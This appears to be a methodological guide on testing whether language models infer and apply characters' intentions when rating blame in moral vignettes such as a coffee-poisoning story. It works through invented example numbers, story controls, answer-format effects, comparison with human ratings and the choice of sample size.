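All the numbers in this example are invented. A model gives the following average blame ratings.

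| Version | Nobody dies | The co-worker dies |
|---|---|---|
| Stated, innocent | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Stated, harmful | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Evidence only, innocent | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Evidence only, harmful | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Neither | 1.2 | |

A harmful intention adds 4 points of blame when the story states it, however the story ends, but 1.0 point when the story gives only evidence of it.

In separate conversations, the model identifies the stated intention every time. When the story gives only evidence of the intention, the model says that Grace wanted to poison her co-worker in 82% of the harmful stories and 2% of the innocent ones, so its average accuracy across the two kinds of story is 90%. The story's outcome makes no difference to these answers.

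The formula derived earlier, *w*(2*a* − 1), gives the effect to expect if misreading were the only difference between the two kinds of story. With *w* = 4 and *a* = 0.9, it comes to 4 × 0.8 = 3.2. The observed effect is 1.0, so the difference between the stated and evidence versions divides as follows:

- total difference: 4.0 − 1.0 = 3.0
- explained by misreading: 4.0 − 3.2 = 0.8
- not explained by misreading: 3.2 − 1.0 = 2.2

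The 2.2 points come from the ratings for the harmful evidence. When nobody dies, a model that used its own reading of that evidence would give an average rating of 1 + 0.82 × 4, or about 4.3, but this model gives 2.1. For the innocent evidence, the expected and observed ratings are both about 1.1. The model is therefore much too lenient towards a woman it usually identifies as a poisoner.

The version with neither clues nor a statement helps to interpret the 90%. Suppose the model answers "poison" 5% of the time in that version and "sweeten" the rest of the time. The innocent clues then raise the share of "sweeten" answers only from 95% to 98%, which is weak evidence that the model uses them. The harmful clues raise the share of "poison" answers from 5% to 82%, which is much stronger evidence. Answering "sweeten" 95% of the time without clues or a statement is also overconfident, since the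 right answer for that version is that the story doesn't settle the matter.

### Four patterns

Other models could produce quite different results. The table gives four possibilities, again with invented numbers.

| Pattern | Effect when stated | Correct identification | Expected effect with evidence only | Observed effect with evidence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and weighs | 4.0 | 90% | 3.2 | 3.1 |
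| Reads but does not apply | 4.0 | 90% | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Weighs but cannot read | 4.0 | 50% | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Does neither | 0.2 | 50% | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A model that reads and weighs can identify Grace's intention from the clues, and its verdicts change about as much as they should. This is the only pattern in the table that supports trusting the model's verdict when it hasn't been told what Grace wanted. The model might still give intention far more or less weight than people do, and testing that requires a separate comparison.

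The model in the worked example reads the intention but does not apply it. Most of the larger models in *SimpleToM* did something similar with knowledge instead of intention. A single average score can hide this pattern. Saxena and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B scored 51.5% overall on *SimpleToM*, about what guessing would produce on two-option questions. It scored 99.4% on what characters knew but did badly on the other two kinds of question. They therefore recommend reporting the scores separately.

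A model that can weigh intentions but cannot infer unstated ones would do well on the original coffee story and badly on any story that left the intention out. Only the versions that state the intention can distinguish this model from one that can do neither.

The table leaves out a model that identifies 90% of intentions correctly but barely changes its verdict even when the narrator states them. This model also reads intentions without applying them, and telling it what Grace wanted wouldn't help. If the stated effect is 0.2, the expected effect with evidence alone is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and an observed effect of 0.1 leaves just 0.06 unexplained. A researcher who looked only at the unexplained part would conclude that nothing was wrong.

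Real models won't fit these patterns neatly. A model might apply what it reads when judging stories about poison but not when judging stories about broken promises. Its average would then resemble that of a model that partly applies what it reads to every story. Results for individual stories would show the difference.

### When the calculation fails

The expected effect of 3.2 assumes that an intention has the same weight whether the narrator states it or the model infers it. But stating an intention may raise its weight by drawing attention to it. Suppose the model would give an unstated intention a weight of 2.5 instead of 4. The expected effect would then be 2.5 × 0.8 = 2.0, leaving 1.0 point unexplained instead of 2.2.

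Nobes and colleagues cite two studies from 1975 and 1980 in which children judged more by intention when a story stated it than when it was implicit. The children may have given a stated intention more weight or missed the implicit one. A researcher could investigate this in a model by repeating the evidence versions with the added instruction "Consider what Grace was trying to do". If the effect then rose from 1.0 to about 3.2, the model could use an intention it had inferred but usually didn't consider it. If the effect stayed at 1.0, inattention would be a less likely explanation.

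Uncertainty can also make a model look as if it ignores what it reads. A model that rates Grace as probably a poisoner must still choose one answer, and might choose "poison" every time, even though it could reasonably blame her less than a confessed poisoner. The researcher can ask for a probability instead. Suppose the model gives poisoning an average probability of 60% in the harmful stories and 2% in the innocent ones. If its blame rises in proportion to the probability, the expected effect is 4 × (0.60 − 0.02), or about 2.3. That would leave only 1.3 points unexplained. A cautious judge might withhold blame until nearly certain of Grace's guilt, which would lower the expected effect further even if the judge had applied everything it read.

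The clues might also affect the verdict directly. Suppose the word "toxic" adds a point of blame regardless of what the model thinks Grace wanted. Since the label appears in both the stated and evidence versions, the true weight of the intention is 3, and the expected effect with evidence only is 3 × 0.8 + 1 = 3.4. The unexplained part hardly changes, at 2.4 points, but the observed effect of 1.0 now comes entirely from the word, so the model isn't using the inferred intention. A researcher could test for a direct effect by putting the "toxic" label on a container that Grace never touches.

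Finally, the calculation can fail at the ends of the rating scale. If a stated intention to poison already gets 10 out of 10, the measured weight may be too low, which would make the expected effect too low as well. Milder stories, in which the worst case gets a 7 or 8, would leave room for higher ratings.

### Controls on the stories

The researcher should write several paraphrases of each stated intention and have people confirm which ones mean the same thing. For example, "Grace is trying to make her co-worker ill" describes a less serious aim than "Grace means to poison her co-worker". A model's verdict should stay about the same across paraphrases that share a meaning.

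Negation is a harder test for a model that responds to individual words. "Grace does not want to poison her co-worker, only to sweeten her coffee" contains the word "poison" but describes an innocent intention. If the model assigns Grace more blame anyway, it may be reacting to the word. But the denial itself could also raise the blame, because it's odd for a narrator to deny something nobody had suggested, and a human reader might become suspicious too.

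Another control is a stated intention that has nothing to do with the harm. The narrator could say that Grace wants to poison the rats in her cellar when she gets home, or that she wants to feed the birds in her garden. Neither sentence should much affect how the model judges what Grace does with the coffee. If the model assigns one more point of blame with the sentence about rats than with the one about birds, perhaps one of the original 4 points comes from unpleasant wording or a general impression of Grace. The sentence about rats might also suggest that she knows about poisons, so a small increase isn't necessarily a mistake.

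Since the coffee story may be in models' training data, the researcher should write new stories for the experiment, with the same structure but different settings and plots, and keep them unpublished until testing is complete. Changing only Grace's name and the factory would leave the story recognisable.

People should also read each evidence version and rate how clear the intention is. If they disagree about what Grace wanted, a model's "wrong" answer may be reasonable. Sweetman and McManus included a check of this kind in *Stimulus-category confounds reduce, but do not explain, different roles of intent*. On a scale from 0 to 6, their participants rated deliberate acts as 3.49 points more intentional than accidental ones. Those participants were told whether the act was deliberate, so clues alone would probably produce a smaller difference. The researcher can also use the ratings to calculate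 an expected effect for people and see whether people also fall short of it.

### Answer formats

The wording of the answer options needs as much care as the stories. Oh and Demberg asked models about a self-driving car whose brakes fail, leaving a choice between two groups of potential victims. Changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", as mentioned earlier, altered 19.8% of Llama-3.1-70B's answers. When they swapped the two "Case" labels but kept the descriptions in the same order, the model changed 36.7% of its answers. They tried 16 formats, including different punctuation between sections. Only 12.6% of the model's answers were the same in every format, and the three smaller models were even less consistent.

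These were hard dilemmas, so a slight preference for a label could easily change the answer. Oh and Demberg report high accuracy across formats when one option killed people and the other spared them. A question about what Grace intended has a right answer if the clues are clear, so it may be less sensitive to format than a blame rating, but the researcher should test both.

Oh and Demberg also found that the order of the options had created false preferences in the earlier experiment they were replicating. The option that favoured the larger group came first about three times as often as it came second, so a model that always chose the first option would have seemed to favour saving more lives. In the coffee study, the option "to poison her co-worker" should come first and second equally often, in both harmful and innocent stories.

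Yes-or-no questions have a similar problem. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which language models tended to answer "no" more often than "yes", even when the situation was logically identical. A researcher who wants a yes-or-no verdict should ask some copies of the model whether Grace acted wrongly and others whether her action was acceptable. A model that answers "no" to both questions has contradicted itself.

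### Comparing a model with people

Researchers often report the correlation between a model's ratings and people's. A correlation measures whether the two sets rise and fall together, so it can be perfect even when the model gives intention the wrong weight. Suppose a model rated the four kinds of story 1.25, 1.55, 1.95 and 2.35, while the people in Young and Saxe's 2009 experiment rated them 1.5, 2.1, 2.9 and 3.7. The correlation would be exactly 1, but a harmful belief would have half as large an effect on the model's ratings as on people's.

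Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) summarises a similar result from an experiment led by Matthew Grizzard. The researchers compared predictions from text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o with the average ratings that 940 people gave to 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The correlations were high, but ChatGPT's ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of the situations. It tended to rate good and neutral actions too favourably and bad actions too harshly.

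The models also used few distinct ratings. Across the 60 situations, one gave nine different scores and the other gave 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. Part of this difference may arise because an average over many people can fall almost anywhere between two points on a scale. But if a model gives the same score to situations that people judge quite differently, it could also give the same score to two versions of Grace's story, which would hide a small effect of intention.

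*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* also found agreement in direction but not in size. GPT-4 models from 2023 and early 2024 mostly shared people's preferences about whom a self-driving car should spare, but often held them more strongly. On a scale where 0 means no preference, people scored 0.6 for sparing humans over animals and the models scored above 0.9. For sparing those who were obeying the law, people scored 0.3 and the models scored 0.6.

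The researcher should therefore compare the sizes of the intention effects, in points on the same scale, as well as the correlations. If stating a harmful intention in a story raises people's blame ratings by 2 points and a model's by 4, the model weighs stated intentions twice as heavily as people do, even if its ratings correlate closely with theirs.

### How many stories, and which statistical model

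Whether an effect appears can depend on the analysis, as the reanalysis mentioned earlier shows. The original study, *Reexamining the role of intent in moral judgements of purity violations*, tested whether intention matters less for disgusting acts than for harmful ones. In it, 237 people judged acts of both kinds that somebody did on purpose or by accident. The original analysis found no reliable difference (*p* = .079).

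Many of the ratings were bunched at the ends of the scale, and when Sweetman and McManus treated them as ordered categories, the difference became significant (*p* = .04). But this is limited support, because the Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, still didn't clearly favour either one.

A more convincing explanation of the original result is that the study used only 14 stories. Sweetman and McManus calculated that a study with so few would have at most a 25% chance of detecting a small effect, however many people took part. They repeated the experiment with 226 people and 70 stories. In one story, a man leaving a subway car either pulls the emergency brake or farts, deliberately or by accident. Intention made 0.49 points more difference to the harmful acts than to the disgusting ones, almost the same as the 0.51 points in the original data. This time the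 result was significant (*p* < .001), even under the original kind of analysis.

A study needs more than a few stories, even though a researcher can cheaply ask a language model about one story thousands of times. Repetition gives a precise estimate of how the model judges that story, but it can't show whether the model would treat another story the same way. The number of stories needed depends on how much results vary between stories and how small an effect the study needs to detect, so the researcher should run simulations before choosing it. The 70 stories that Sweetman and McManus needed are a useful starting point, but other studies may need more or fewer.

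The researcher should also check that the unexplained gap of 2.2 points still appears in an analysis that doesn't assume equal steps on the blame scale. If the gap is small, a non-significant result doesn't show that the model applies everything it reads. The researcher should decide in advance how large a gap would matter, say half a point, and test whether the data rule out one that large.
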